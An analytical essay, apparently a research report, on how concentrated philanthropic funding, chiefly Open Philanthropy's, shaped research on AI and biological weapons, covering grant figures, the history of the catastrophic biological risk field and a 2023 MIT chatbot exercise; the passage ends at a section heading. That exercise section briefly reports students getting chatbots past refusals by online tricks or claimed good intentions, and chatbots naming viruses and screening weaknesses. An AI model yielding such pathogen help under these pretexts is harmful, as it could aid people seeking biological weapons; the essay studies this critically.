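# How concentrated philanthropic funding shaped research on AI and biological weapons

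## The claim, the funders and how money can steer research

Research on AI and biological weapons examines whether artificial intelligence makes a biological attack easier to carry out, and what would stop one. Governments and AI companies pay for part of this research, and private donors pay for much of the rest. The largest of these donors by far is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It was already making biosecurity grants in 2017, years before people could ask chatbots about virology.

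That history raises the suspicion that researchers may worry about AI and bioweapons because their donors worried first. The claim has a strong form and a weak form, which are easily confused. In the strong form, the donors' beliefs determined the agenda, and if they had believed something else, researchers would have studied other threats or reached less alarming conclusions about these ones. In the weak form, researchers would have studied much the same questions anyway, but the donors made the work happen sooner and in greater volume, while some neighbouring questions went unfunded. Readers should discount the literature as a whole if the strong form is true, but if only the weak form is true, individual results stand and the concern is the questions that nobody studied.

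Most of the disagreements depend on a few terms. A *threat model* is an account of who might cause harm, how, and which obstacle AI would remove for them. An amateur working alone and a government laboratory face different obstacles, so findings about the amateur do not apply to the laboratory. *Uplift* is how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet. *Novice uplift* is uplift to people without biological training, and *expert uplift* is uplift to trained scientists, including those in a state programme. Measuring either requires a *control group* of participants who do the same task without the AI model.

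A *model evaluation* is cheaper and tests what the AI model itself can do, here in biology. Evaluators use the score to judge how dangerous the model is. A high score does not establish how much a person would gain from using the model, partly because written instructions do not convey *tacit knowledge*, the skill people learn by doing and by working beside others. *Synthesis screening* means checking orders for custom DNA, and the customers who place them, before the maker ships the DNA. A *global catastrophic biological risk* is the risk of a biological event so large that governments and societies could not contain it. Open Philanthropy chose to fund that category, which is much narrower than infectious disease.

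### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 up to about September. A copy of the biosecurity fund's own page from earlier in 2026, held on the reference site Longterm Wiki, gives a lifetime total of just over $260 million across more than 140 grants. Coefficient Giving spends more on AI safety, with $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on course for 2026.

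None of these figures is a total for AI and bioweapons. The biosecurity budget also covers much other work. *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, a notice of the 2026 call, lists clean air, protective equipment and policy advocacy alongside safeguards for AI and biotechnology. The grants list on Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page includes $754,525 for a University of Pretoria study of far-UVC, a germ-killing ultraviolet light. It also includes a $2.32 million grant, labelled as AI risk, to the advocacy group Global Shield, so the two budgets partly overlap.

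Beside what the world spends on outbreaks of every kind, all of this is small.

| Who spends | Roughly how much | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30m (2024), $65m (2025), over $150m (2026 to September) | Physical defences, AI and biotechnology safeguards, policy, training |
| Four donors focused on catastrophic biological risk, Open Philanthropy among them | $43m a year, around 2023 | Everything these donors spend on biosecurity |
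| All charitable foundations | $1bn a year, around 2023 | Mostly vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on how germs cause disease |
| US government | $23bn to $24bn in 2023 | Health, defence and foreign-aid departments |
| All governments | Up to $100bn a year, perhaps half that | An extrapolation from about 1% of public health budgets |

Every row except the top one is based on a count that one researcher made in about forty hours, around the start of 2024, under contract to Open Philanthropy. The count is probably right to within a factor of two or three. By that count, the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million a year) and the Gates Foundation (about $330 million) were much larger funders than Open Philanthropy, which ranked between fourth and eighth among foundations.

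The ranking is completely different for catastrophic biological risk, which received only about 4% of foundation money. Open Philanthropy supplied $30 million of that (about 70%), Effective Giving $10 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $1.7 million and Founders Pledge $1 million. All four are part of or close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money does the most good. For work explicitly on AI and biology, the researcher had trouble finding any funding from outside the movement and guessed that the total was between $1 million and $10 million a year.

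Some of this concentration is an artefact of how the funding was counted. The category total is the sum of giving by donors who shared a certain outlook, and it excludes the Wellcome Trust's surveillance funding, which would also help against an engineered virus. Still, it seems right that as of 2024 Open Philanthropy was a minor funder of pandemic defence but almost the only private funder of research on whether AI helps people build biological weapons.

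Other funders have since entered the field. In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with backing that Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts at up to £300 million. According to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the government is providing £100 million over an unstated period, and the companies' £200 million consists of computing credits, model access and technical support, not cash. The Hewlett Foundation, an older American donor, is funding a study of whether AI models' test scores track real laboratory ability, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation has made "AI Resilience" one of its first three programmes.

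Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Coefficient Giving itself holds AI and biosecurity investments. It has promised future equity from them to the Against Malaria Foundation, which announced the pledge in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

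### How a grant changes a field

Funders steer research most plainly by choosing topics, and their calls for proposals come with a threat model. In its 2026 call, Coefficient Giving told applicants that AI could lower barriers for people pursuing novel biological weapons, and asked for an expression of interest of at most 500 words. Someone who thinks the real barrier is tacit knowledge, which AI does not supply, can still apply, but has to use some of those words to dispute the premise. That leaves less room to describe the plan than competitors who accept the premise have.

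Then the funder chooses people. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This makes approval fast. One recent $10 million grant, for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, took 12 days from first conversation to approval. It also means that two people's sense of who is sensible can decide a great deal. The funder does not always choose people who share its views. Open Philanthropy once gave $1,391,169 for work estimating how likely biological threats are, and part of it went to a project led by Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, who is known for stressing how much the need for tacit knowledge holds weapons programmes back.

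A funder can also found organisations. Coefficient Giving's staff see this as part of their job when they think a needed organisation doesn't exist, and they encourage existing grantees to propose bigger plans. Their largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new organisation, Resolution, for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). A new organisation probably advances a research agenda more than project grants of the same value, because it hires and trains people who keep looking for problems within its remit long after the first grant is paid.

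Convening is harder to measure in money. Gerdkamp, Luetke Lanfer and Saint (2026), in *Private capital in a public field*, interviewed 11 people about the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust in Germany. Several described the meetings that foundations host, and the private conversations around them, as a source of influence in their own right. The biosecurity field is small enough that funders share a newsletter with the groups that do research and advocacy. The July issue of GCBR Organization Updates (2026) carried news from two funders, Coefficient Giving and Sentinel Bio, alongside news from two such groups, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Blueprint Biosecurity.

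Finally, researchers guess what a funder wants and supply it before anyone asks. One of the German interviewees, from the private sector, said "you are following the money, you are following the funders priority". Another thought that an organisation that gets more than half its income from one source becomes "some kind of sock puppet". *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) argues that funders state openly which science they want, while applicants infer from past awards which researchers and institutions the funder rates highly.

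Anticipation leaves almost no trace, so it is easy to allege but hard to test. The German interviews by Gerdkamp and colleagues do not test it, because they recorded only perceptions. Only two of the nine people they approached at foundations agreed to talk. Several of those who refused, mostly in government and philanthropy, were afraid that readers would recognise them or that taking part would hurt them professionally. Their fear is some evidence of anticipation, though weak.

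### What it costs to move a scientist

In *The Direction of Biomedical Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2016) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. Nobody can assign academics to topics, so anyone who wants to redirect them has to change their incentives. Myers used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which sometimes issues calls for work on a particular subject. For each call, he could compare how close the subject was to a scientist's earlier work, how much money was on offer, and whether the scientist applied. Scientists were less likely to apply when the subject was further from their earlier work, and more likely to apply when the call offered more money. The ratio of these two effects gives the dollars needed to offset each unit of distance.

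Redirecting scientists is expensive. According to the working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a scientist will change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", only for four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary for general readers, also gives the $1 million figure but describes the premium as an award about 65% larger. That is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase, and may come from a different version of the paper or a different baseline. The abstract of the final version, Myers (2020), *The Elasticity of Science*, gives no dollar figure and calls the amount "substantial". It adds that more productive scientists tend to take up the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

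Familiarity with the topic mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity to the call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. ACSH notes that many researchers who did change direction drifted back to their old interests when the award ended.

If donors steered research on AI and bioweapons, they most likely did it by choosing whom to fund, and persuasion played little part. At $1 million a year per scientist, Open Philanthropy's entire 2024 biosecurity budget would have paid for a slight change of direction by thirty people, which seems to count against the strong form of the claim. But Myers studied established scientists with laboratories to run and reputations in a speciality. The funder of a new field can look for people whose views are already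 close to its own, which Myers's evidence suggests is much cheaper, and can find them before they specialise.

Even when a funder changes what scientists propose, it may have less effect on what they publish. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares health programmes of the European Union and the NIH, and finds that strategic funding clearly reshaped the portfolio of projects but had more moderate effects on the resulting papers. The paper attributes this to structural constraints on health knowledge that a funder cannot remove. A more cynical explanation is that scientists write the proposal the funder wants and then do a fair amount of the work they had already planned.

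How a funder selects proposals also matters. Between 2013 and 2021, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany let a jury choose some of the proposals that had passed expert review and drew others by lot. Parr and colleagues report that the scheme brought in more women and more early-career researchers, and that the lottery's projects produced as many publications and patent applications as the jury's. So a jury's preferences can affect who gets funded without improving the research, at least by those crude measures.

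Philanthropists are unusually free to fund what they like. Weinryb, Blomgren and Wedlin (2018), in *Rationalizing Science*, spoke to representatives of 51 funders of human embryonic stem cell research: public agencies, companies, charities that raise money from the public, and independently wealthy philanthropists. The philanthropists expressed the least obligation to the researchers they funded. A donor who doesn't answer to voters or customers, and feels little obligation to grantees, can drop a critic without explaining why, and can also hire one.

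Biologists had noticed this influence before AI was involved. In a 2020 exercise to identify emerging issues, 38 experts listed philanthropy's influence on research agendas among those likely to be most relevant within five years. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) credited donors with steady funding for work that governments neglect, but criticized weak accountability. One of the paper's many authors, however, came from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that shared in Open Philanthropy's grants on the likelihood of biological threats.

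### Selection without dishonesty: an invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 honest and equally competent researchers each send a proposal to a single funder. Fifty are alarmed about AI and bioweapons, and fifty are sceptical. The funder's staff are alarmed too, and they accept 80% of the alarmed researchers' proposals and 20% of the sceptics', perhaps only because an argument tends to look better worked out to people who already believe it. Forty alarmed researchers and ten sceptics get grants. If each grant produces one paper, alarmed papers would outnumber sceptical ones four to one, even though nobody lied or slanted a result.

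In a second round, if the next 100 applicants resemble the first round's winners, because winners train students and unsuccessful applicants find other work, 80 will be alarmed and 20 sceptical. The same acceptance rates then produce 64 grants for alarmed applicants and 4 for sceptical ones, a ratio of 16 to 1.

A second funder with no preference would help a lot. If one had paid for 50 more projects in the first round, 25 from each camp, the tally would be 65 to 35. That is still lopsided, but the sceptics would have a literature of their own.

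The example counts authors by what they believed beforehand, but how much those beliefs affect their conclusions depends on the type of work. The effect is probably large in an essay or an expert's risk assessment. In a trial with a control group, an alarmed researcher can get a null result and a sceptic can find a risk they didn't expect. The funder's preference determines which of these trials happen but has much less influence on their results.

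The alarmed proposals may really have been better. In that case, accepting 80% of them was good judgement, and an outsider comparing the forty grants with the ten could not distinguish that from bias.

### Rival explanations and five questions

A lopsided literature alone is therefore poor evidence that donors made it lopsided. Funders and researchers may share beliefs that both got from somewhere else. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), an article from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, sets out a threat model very like the one in Coefficient Giving's call, in which cheaper bioengineering and better AI lower the barrier until even poorly resourced groups might make something worse than a natural virus. Perhaps everyone was convinced by the same arguments. But Coefficient Giving also recommends BlueDot's programmes to newcomers, so shared belief and donor influence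 are hard to separate.

Researchers may also sort themselves, with worried ones applying to worried funders and sceptics looking elsewhere or avoiding the subject. In the invented example, an even-handed funder with 80 alarmed applicants and 20 sceptical ones would also end up with a ratio of four to one. Distinguishing this sorting from selection by the funder would require the rejected applications, which funders rarely publish.

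AI companies and governments have their own reasons to want this research. A company that sells access to a model needs some idea of what customers might do with it, and a regulator needs a basis for its rules. OpenAI now runs a biodefence programme for vetted developers and US government partners, which it described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* in May 2026. Somebody would probably have built biology tests for AI models without Open Philanthropy, though perhaps later, and perhaps not the same tests.

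The worry may have been sound from the start, or have become so since. Scharfman and Strahle point to AI models that now beat experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Those scores don't show that the models make it easier to build a biological weapon, but advances like these could make a threat model that looked speculative in 2020 look prudent in 2026, even without any donor's influence.

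These explanations can all be partly true together, and their proportions probably differ from one line of research to the next. Five questions help to separate them in a particular case:

1. Did the idea exist before the money?
2. Who else paid?
3. Could the work have contradicted the funder?
4. What did it find?
5. Did later claims follow the finding?

If an idea predates the funding, that counts against the strong form of the claim, though a donor may still have chosen it over competing ideas. If a government or company independently paid for the same kind of work, its results are the nearest thing available to a control group for the donor's influence. Whether a study could have contradicted its funder depends mostly on its design. A trial with an outcome measure fixed in advance could have done so, but a commissioned essay on how bad things might get mostly could not, so its alarming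 conclusion adds little evidence.

The most revealing evidence is what people say after a study, especially one with a null result. They may tone down their claims, or they may shift to another threat model that still justifies alarm, for example from novices to experts or from today's AI models to next year's. This shift can be legitimate, because experts do differ from novices and AI models do improve between studies. It becomes suspicious when people always look for a new reason to worry after a null result but never look for a reason to relax after an alarming one.

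## Global catastrophic biological risk as a funded field, 2014 to 2019

Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity several years before chatbots could discuss biology. Its influence is easier to see in this case than in any later one because no AI company had a product to test and most other foundations had left the field. The US government was spending far more, but mostly on programmes with broader purposes.

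### How Open Philanthropy chose biosecurity

In 2013 Open Philanthropy was still a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was looking for causes. Its first investigation of the subject, still online as Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, was "rather cursory" by its own description. Staff read some documents and talked to four people. One was Tom Inglesby, head of the Center for Health Security, a think tank then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and later at Johns Hopkins University. The staff also relied on researchers at his center for a spending figure. Those researchers estimated that the US government spent $5.6 billion in the field in 2012, with less than a tenth going to programmes devoted only to biosecurity.

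Private money was scarce. The Sloan Foundation had spent about $44 million between 2000 and 2010 and then stopped, and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left the field. The only funder the staff could find with a dedicated programme was the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million in 2011. A new funder spending a few million dollars a year would probably become the largest private funder in the field almost immediately.

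In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) compared biosecurity with the risks from asteroids, volcanoes, AI and other sources. He asked how bad each could be, how many others were already working on it, and whether a donor could do anything useful. He conceded that catastrophic risks do badly on the last test, because a donor would struggle to know whether it was reducing them. He put biosecurity first anyway, partly because a little foundation money might influence the much larger government budget. Open Philanthropy (2015) then made hiring a biosecurity specialist the top priority of its work on catastrophic risks. Jaime Yassif became the programme officer who led its biosecurity work.

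### From pandemics to the collapse of civilisation

In 2014 Open Philanthropy's staff thought that natural pandemics, especially influenza, were probably the greatest current threat, and that engineered pathogens might overtake them later. But Zabel (2017), speaking for Open Philanthropy at an effective altruism conference, guessed that deliberate attacks were the biggest risk, natural outbreaks were a low risk, and accidents were somewhere in between.

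The change came largely from Zabel's narrower focus on events that could permanently derail civilisation. She thought such an event would have to be worse than either world war or the 1918 flu, which implied deaths in the hundreds of millions or billions. Ebola and Zika were tragedies, but they fell outside this category, as did most of what biosecurity researchers were working on.

Zabel's case against natural risks resembled a calculation Berger had already made. Humans have existed for several hundred thousand years. If nature had a 10% chance of wiping them out in every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting 300,000 years would be 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. The natural risk is therefore probably below 10% per 10,000 years. Berger noted that this argument is weakened by the fact that only survivors can make the calculation. It also doesn't apply to engineered pathogens, which are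 too new to have a track record. Zabel granted that catastrophic attacks had little precedent either.

A funder concerned with all outbreaks would put influenza near the top of its list. Open Philanthropy focused on outbreaks that could end civilisation, which gave engineered pathogens a higher priority, even though nobody had seen one do such damage. It was therefore already worried that technology would put catastrophic weapons within reach of more people, well before language models raised the same concern. Zabel listed states, small groups and individuals as possible attackers, and said her colleagues had no strong view about which mattered most.

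### Sixteen million dollars for Johns Hopkins

Open Philanthropy's first large grants in the field went to Inglesby's center, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It gave $2.7 million for the center's fellowship programme for emerging biosecurity leaders (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In January 2017 it gave $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant up to that point. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), the grant was made because there had been little recent work on catastrophic biological risks and little independent policy research on biosecurity of any kind.

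The funder expected the center's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million. Spread evenly, $16 million is $5.3 million a year, so a single donor would supply about two-thirds of the new budget. That exceeds the one-half share at which one of the German interviewees in the previous section expected an organisation to turn into a sock puppet.

The money was mostly unrestricted, however, and the center planned to spend about a third of its total funds and staff time on catastrophic risks and the rest on ordinary health security. A third of its $8 million budget was about $2.7 million, the amount by which the budget was due to grow, so spending on the older work didn't have to shrink. That work could still lose staff time, because the center couldn't double its number of experienced researchers in a year. About $1.5 million a year was to buy staff out of projects they considered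 less important, so some of them were probably glad to be redirected.

Open Philanthropy knew that the center gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did. It wrote that it was "not particularly concerned" about this, because it planned to choose priority projects together with the center, which was open to "ongoing input". It also hoped the grant would make the center less dependent on government contracts, which had taken up its leaders' time and, in the funder's view, made their advice less candid. The grant could let the center speak more freely about the government while also giving it a strong reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought.

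Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017) described the grant as support first for health security and public health preparedness, and second for work on the most serious biological risks. The center's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) listed global catastrophic biological risks as a separate priority area, alongside pandemic flu, biosafety and community resilience.

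### A definition and a special issue

Later in 2017 the center published a working definition of global catastrophic biological risk in its journal, *Health Security*. *For the Good of the Globe*, a later article on what states owe the rest of the world, quotes the core of the definition, a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control.

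The center's definition was wider than the funder's. COVID-19 arguably meets the center's test, since governments failed to control it and it led to around fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but it falls far short of Zabel's threshold. So the center did not simply copy its donor's category. Two years later, though, its short definition had moved closer to the donor's. In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019) wrote of developments that could harm the human species as a whole or radically change the course of civilisation. They used a similar definition in their interviews, and credited it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to a 2015 GiveWell blog post about the long-term importance of such risks.

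The definition appeared in a special issue, directly followed by a two-page essay by Yassif, the funder's own programme officer. She acknowledged that experts mostly saw such events as very unlikely and rarely published on them. Open Philanthropy took this as evidence of neglect. Experts may have been overlooking something important, but they may also have considered the subject and decided that their time was better spent elsewhere.

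Zabel's third explanation was that until very recently it had been "kind of taboo" to discuss events with more than a million deaths. She suspected this was partly because funding was hard to get, so researchers chose to study small outbreaks and attacks, which happen more often and make their work look relevant. She was probably at least partly right. COVID-19 killed more than a million people within a year, and researchers who avoid discussing events of that size overlook a real risk. But a pandemic on that scale doesn't justify a category that starts at hundreds of millions of deaths.

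A year after the special issue, Zabel (2018), in *Open Philanthropy Project Update on Biosecurity*, cited it as a sign that the field was becoming interested. But the center had invited the contributors, according to the GHS Index, a ranking of countries' preparedness that the center helped create, so the issue is weaker evidence of interest than it seems. The contributors also didn't all accept the center's view. In *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Palmer, Tiu and colleagues observed that people could not agree on examples even of the broader category, global catastrophic risk. Some held that epidemics were its only historical examples, and others that epidemics didn't qualify.

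The natural way to measure the change would be to count papers using the term before and after 2017. A cruder measure is the reference list in the 2019 report by Schoch-Spana and colleagues. They wrote that only a "small set" of scientists and organisations had begun to think systematically about these risks, citing eighteen references. Seven are the websites of organisations, including Open Philanthropy and the Hopkins center itself. Ten are articles from the 2017 issue of *Health Security*. The last, a 2008 book chapter on plagues and pandemics, is the only publication from before the grant.

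The count somewhat exaggerates the change, because the center's staff were likely to cite their own journal and older work on the same dangers didn't use the new label. Still, the literature under that name came almost entirely from one issue of one journal, and the center that edited the journal got most of its money from one donor. In its biography of Yassif, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, her later employer, credits the about $40 million in grants she managed with having "rebuilt the field" and with "the emergence of a new discussion about global catastrophic biological risks".

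### What other experts thought

Open Philanthropy also funded the research behind the 2019 report, which gives the best evidence of how people outside the circle saw the category. In 2017 the Hopkins team interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries and 19 disciplines, including life scientists, plague historians, public health officials and security specialists. The team asked what would count as a global catastrophic biological risk, how to prevent or contain one, and how to talk about it persuasively.

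The experts had no shared definition of global catastrophic biological risk. Most thought first of natural pandemics such as the 1918 flu and the Black Death. Some included malaria, dengue and HIV, which kill millions but not all at once. Those who named engineered pathogens thought these were more likely than natural ones to permanently damage humanity. Many of the experts believed that cheaper biotechnology was making such an event more likely. The funder's threat model therefore had support among people who knew the technology, but it was far from the common view.

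Those who commented on the term "global catastrophic biological risk" disliked it more often than they liked it. Some thought it awkward or apocalyptic, and others warned that it could look like a "boutique interest of the developed world" because it set aside diseases already killing people in poorer countries. Most of those who discussed its global appeal thought it didn't resonate with much of the world.

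Schoch-Spana and colleagues reported all this frankly, and they thanked Open Philanthropy in the study's acknowledgements. But they had designed the project to help people who wanted to promote the issue, and their recommendations followed from that purpose. They advised using "pandemic" to stand for the whole category, stressing solutions, and pointing out the everyday benefits of preparing for the worst. Given that purpose, they could treat an interviewee's doubt about whether the category deserved priority only as a communication problem.

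### Lentzos's objection and the replies

The best-known criticism came from Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, in a 2019 article about Open Philanthropy in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?" She had already responded to Bill Gates's warnings about bioterrorism in *Ignore Bill Gates* (Lentzos, 2017), where she complained that attention was going to the wrong place because, in her view, states matter more than terrorists.

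She argued that biosecurity covers a spectrum from natural disease through laboratory accidents and reckless research to deliberate attack, and that global catastrophes are among the least likely events on it. But Open Philanthropy's funding was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity" and directing it to that narrow part. She feared that heavy investment might irreversibly change the field's thinking, and that the funder had become powerful faster than academics could study its effects.

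The argument has two parts that need different evidence. One is that the risk is too improbable to deserve so much attention. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had in effect already answered this in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They accepted that the chance of human extinction from bioweapons may be low, but argued that reducing it could still be a better use of money than reducing less severe risks, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

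If, for illustration, a pandemic had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, far fewer than malaria causes. A donor who counts only people alive today should probably buy bed nets. If the donor also counts the generations that would otherwise have been born, the expected loss can be thousands of times larger, enough to outweigh all other considerations.

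So "extremely unlikely" doesn't refute someone who values future people that way. But the reply depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie described their estimates as rough and initial. If such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, it matters a lot whether sceptics have the time and money to check it, which leads to the other part of Lentzos's argument.

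Defenders of Open Philanthropy answered the charge of crowding out by saying that nobody had stopped governments from funding work on the rest of the spectrum of biological risks, and that philanthropists should look for neglected problems. Governments did spend far more on the rest. How neglected the catastrophic end was depends on how one counts the spending. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a report for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, Lewis called the problem only "somewhat neglected". He guessed that existing spending, adjusted for quality, was worth about $1 billion a year to the problem, though very little of that work was labelled as being about catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy similarly justified leaving two-thirds of the Hopkins center's effort on general preparedness because many of the same systems would help in a catastrophe.

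Defenders also said that every funder influences the research it pays for. Government contracts had shaped the Hopkins center's work for years, and voters who think about the next election do a poor job of protecting people not yet born. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a field free of influence, but it doesn't address the worry about concentration. Researchers have more room to dissent when there are several funders with different priorities, and work on catastrophic biological risks had little more than one funder.

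If new money brings in new people, nobody has to abandon older work. Open Philanthropy did fund newcomers. In 2018 Zabel reported that its early-career programme had accepted six applicants, and she said she worried that the money might push people into careers the funder didn't yet understand. But training takes years, and Lentzos was complaining about experienced researchers, whose number hardly changes in the short run. Myers's finding that established scientists are expensive to move may not apply to these researchers, because he studied laboratory scientists, and policy researchers in think tanks often depend on whatever grants they can win.

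The evidence that researchers moved into work on catastrophic biological risks is second-hand. One person in the effective altruism movement, who had talked to biosecurity researchers, reported in response to Lentzos that Open Philanthropy's grants had brought in new people and redirected some established ones. The researchers were apparently pleased to have a major new funder but uneasy about how suddenly the fundable topics had changed. They reportedly considered catastrophic risks a valid concern, but not one that should overwhelm everything else. The same person gave no names or numbers, declining to share details in public so that people would keep speaking freely. The account therefore doesn't show whether researchers changed topics because they had been persuaded or because funding was available.

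### The five questions

Fear of a biological catastrophe predated Open Philanthropy's grants. The Hopkins center had staged a simulated smallpox attack for former senior officials in 2005, and Bostrom had co-edited a book on global catastrophic risks in 2008. Biosecurity in general had existed for decades. The funded category of global catastrophic biological risk, with its own name, definition and list of contributors, came with the grants or soon after them. The claim that Open Philanthropy created this category is close to right, since without its funding the subject would probably have remained a chapter in books about global catastrophe.

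Almost nobody else paid for work labeled "global catastrophic biological risk", so there is no body of independently funded research to compare it with. Later donors drew on the same people. For example, the two outside reviewers of Founders Pledge's guide to the subject for philanthropists came from Open Philanthropy and Effective Giving.

Some of the work could have contradicted its funder, Open Philanthropy. Before the large grants, the Hopkins center had surveyed experts on the likelihood of a bioterrorist attack and found that they disagreed considerably, and Open Philanthropy listed that study among the center's most valuable work. Open Philanthropy also paid for a direct check of one premise. Its *David Manheim* (2017) records a $65,308 contract to evaluate the existential risk from infectious disease. That is about 0.4% of the Hopkins grant, although a literature review costs much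 less than a think tank. Most of the money went to staff, training and advocacy, which may be useful but can't produce a null result.

Zabel urged people in the field to be careful about publishing, since a description of a serious threat might help someone carry it out. She said she was withholding one document from a person she trusted because an adviser objected. This caution is reasonable, but it kept outsiders from fully examining the threat model that justified the grants.

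The clearest result came from the interviews, and it was mixed for the funder. Many experts agreed that engineered threats were growing, but few had adopted "global catastrophic biological risk" as a category, and many disliked the name.

Later claims followed the finding to some extent in their vocabulary, since the report recommended talking about pandemics, but the priorities did not change. Zabel had said in 2017 that she wanted "lots of researchers that care about the same risks we care about", and Open Philanthropy continued to build that field. In September 2019 it renewed its support for the Hopkins center with $20.2 million over three years (Open Philanthropy 2019). Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had written for the center's special issue two years earlier, investigated the renewal as a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. Yassif moved from the funder to a grantee, NTI, which announced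 her arrival together with a new Open Philanthropy grant for work on global catastrophic biological risks.

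## The 2023 papers on chatbots and bioweapons

By 2017 Open Philanthropy worried that technology would put catastrophic weapons within reach of more people. In 2023 the worry became much more specific: a chatbot might teach an amateur what only trained biologists used to know. Three short papers from that year did a lot to spread the idea. Each had at least one author with financial ties to Open Philanthropy, and none compared people using a chatbot with people using only the internet.

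### Before chatbots

The idea that technology removes the need for skill is older than both language models and the funder. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic from synthetic DNA, and by 2006 biosecurity researchers were saying that DNA makers should screen their orders. In 2018 the US National Academies published a book-length study, requested by the Defense Department, of what synthetic biology meant for biodefence. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, estimated in 2022 that as many as 30,000 researchers had the skills to assemble an influenza virus.

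Other scholars had long argued that skill was still the main obstacle to making biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributed the failures of past weapons programmes largely to problems with expertise and organisation, which written instructions do little to fix.

Esvelt's 30,000 were trained people. Chatbots might increase that number by tutoring others, since they can explain, answer follow-up questions and suggest what went wrong. Esvelt's group was the first to try testing whether this would be enough for someone with no training.

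### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". Non-scientist students and instructors, none with graduate training in the sciences, formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models, and an hour to find out whether the chatbots would help them cause a pandemic.

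Between them, the chatbots named four viruses, explained in general terms how laboratories make viruses from synthetic DNA, pointed to published protocols, and described weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. They also made mistakes, such as omitting a requirement that makes one of the viruses much harder to produce. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online or by claiming good intentions, and the third encountered no refusals.

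The exercise showed that chatbots in 2023 would discuss these things with amateurs and that their safeguards were weak. It didn't measure uplift, because no fourth group was given an hour with only a search engine. Suppose that a group with chatbots finds eight useful facts out of ten. The chatbots added one if a group with only a search engine would have found seven, and six if it would have found two. The exercise is compatible with either. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they found may not have come from the chatbots.

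The students had heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, which probably helped them ask good questions. None of them did any lab work, and they ran out of time before asking a chatbot to guide them through a protocol.

Soice and colleagues admitted much of this in their methods section, where they called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" without pre-registration or detailed records. They were much bolder in the abstract, where they predicted that once scientists credibly identify a virus that could cause a pandemic, language models will make it widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory experience. They recommended that outside experts test every new model larger than GPT-3, that developers remove the most dangerous papers from training data (under 1% of the biomedical literature, they guessed), and that all DNA makers screen their orders.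 Esvelt, the senior author, was also affiliated with SecureDNA, a foundation that works on such screening.

### Safeguards on and off

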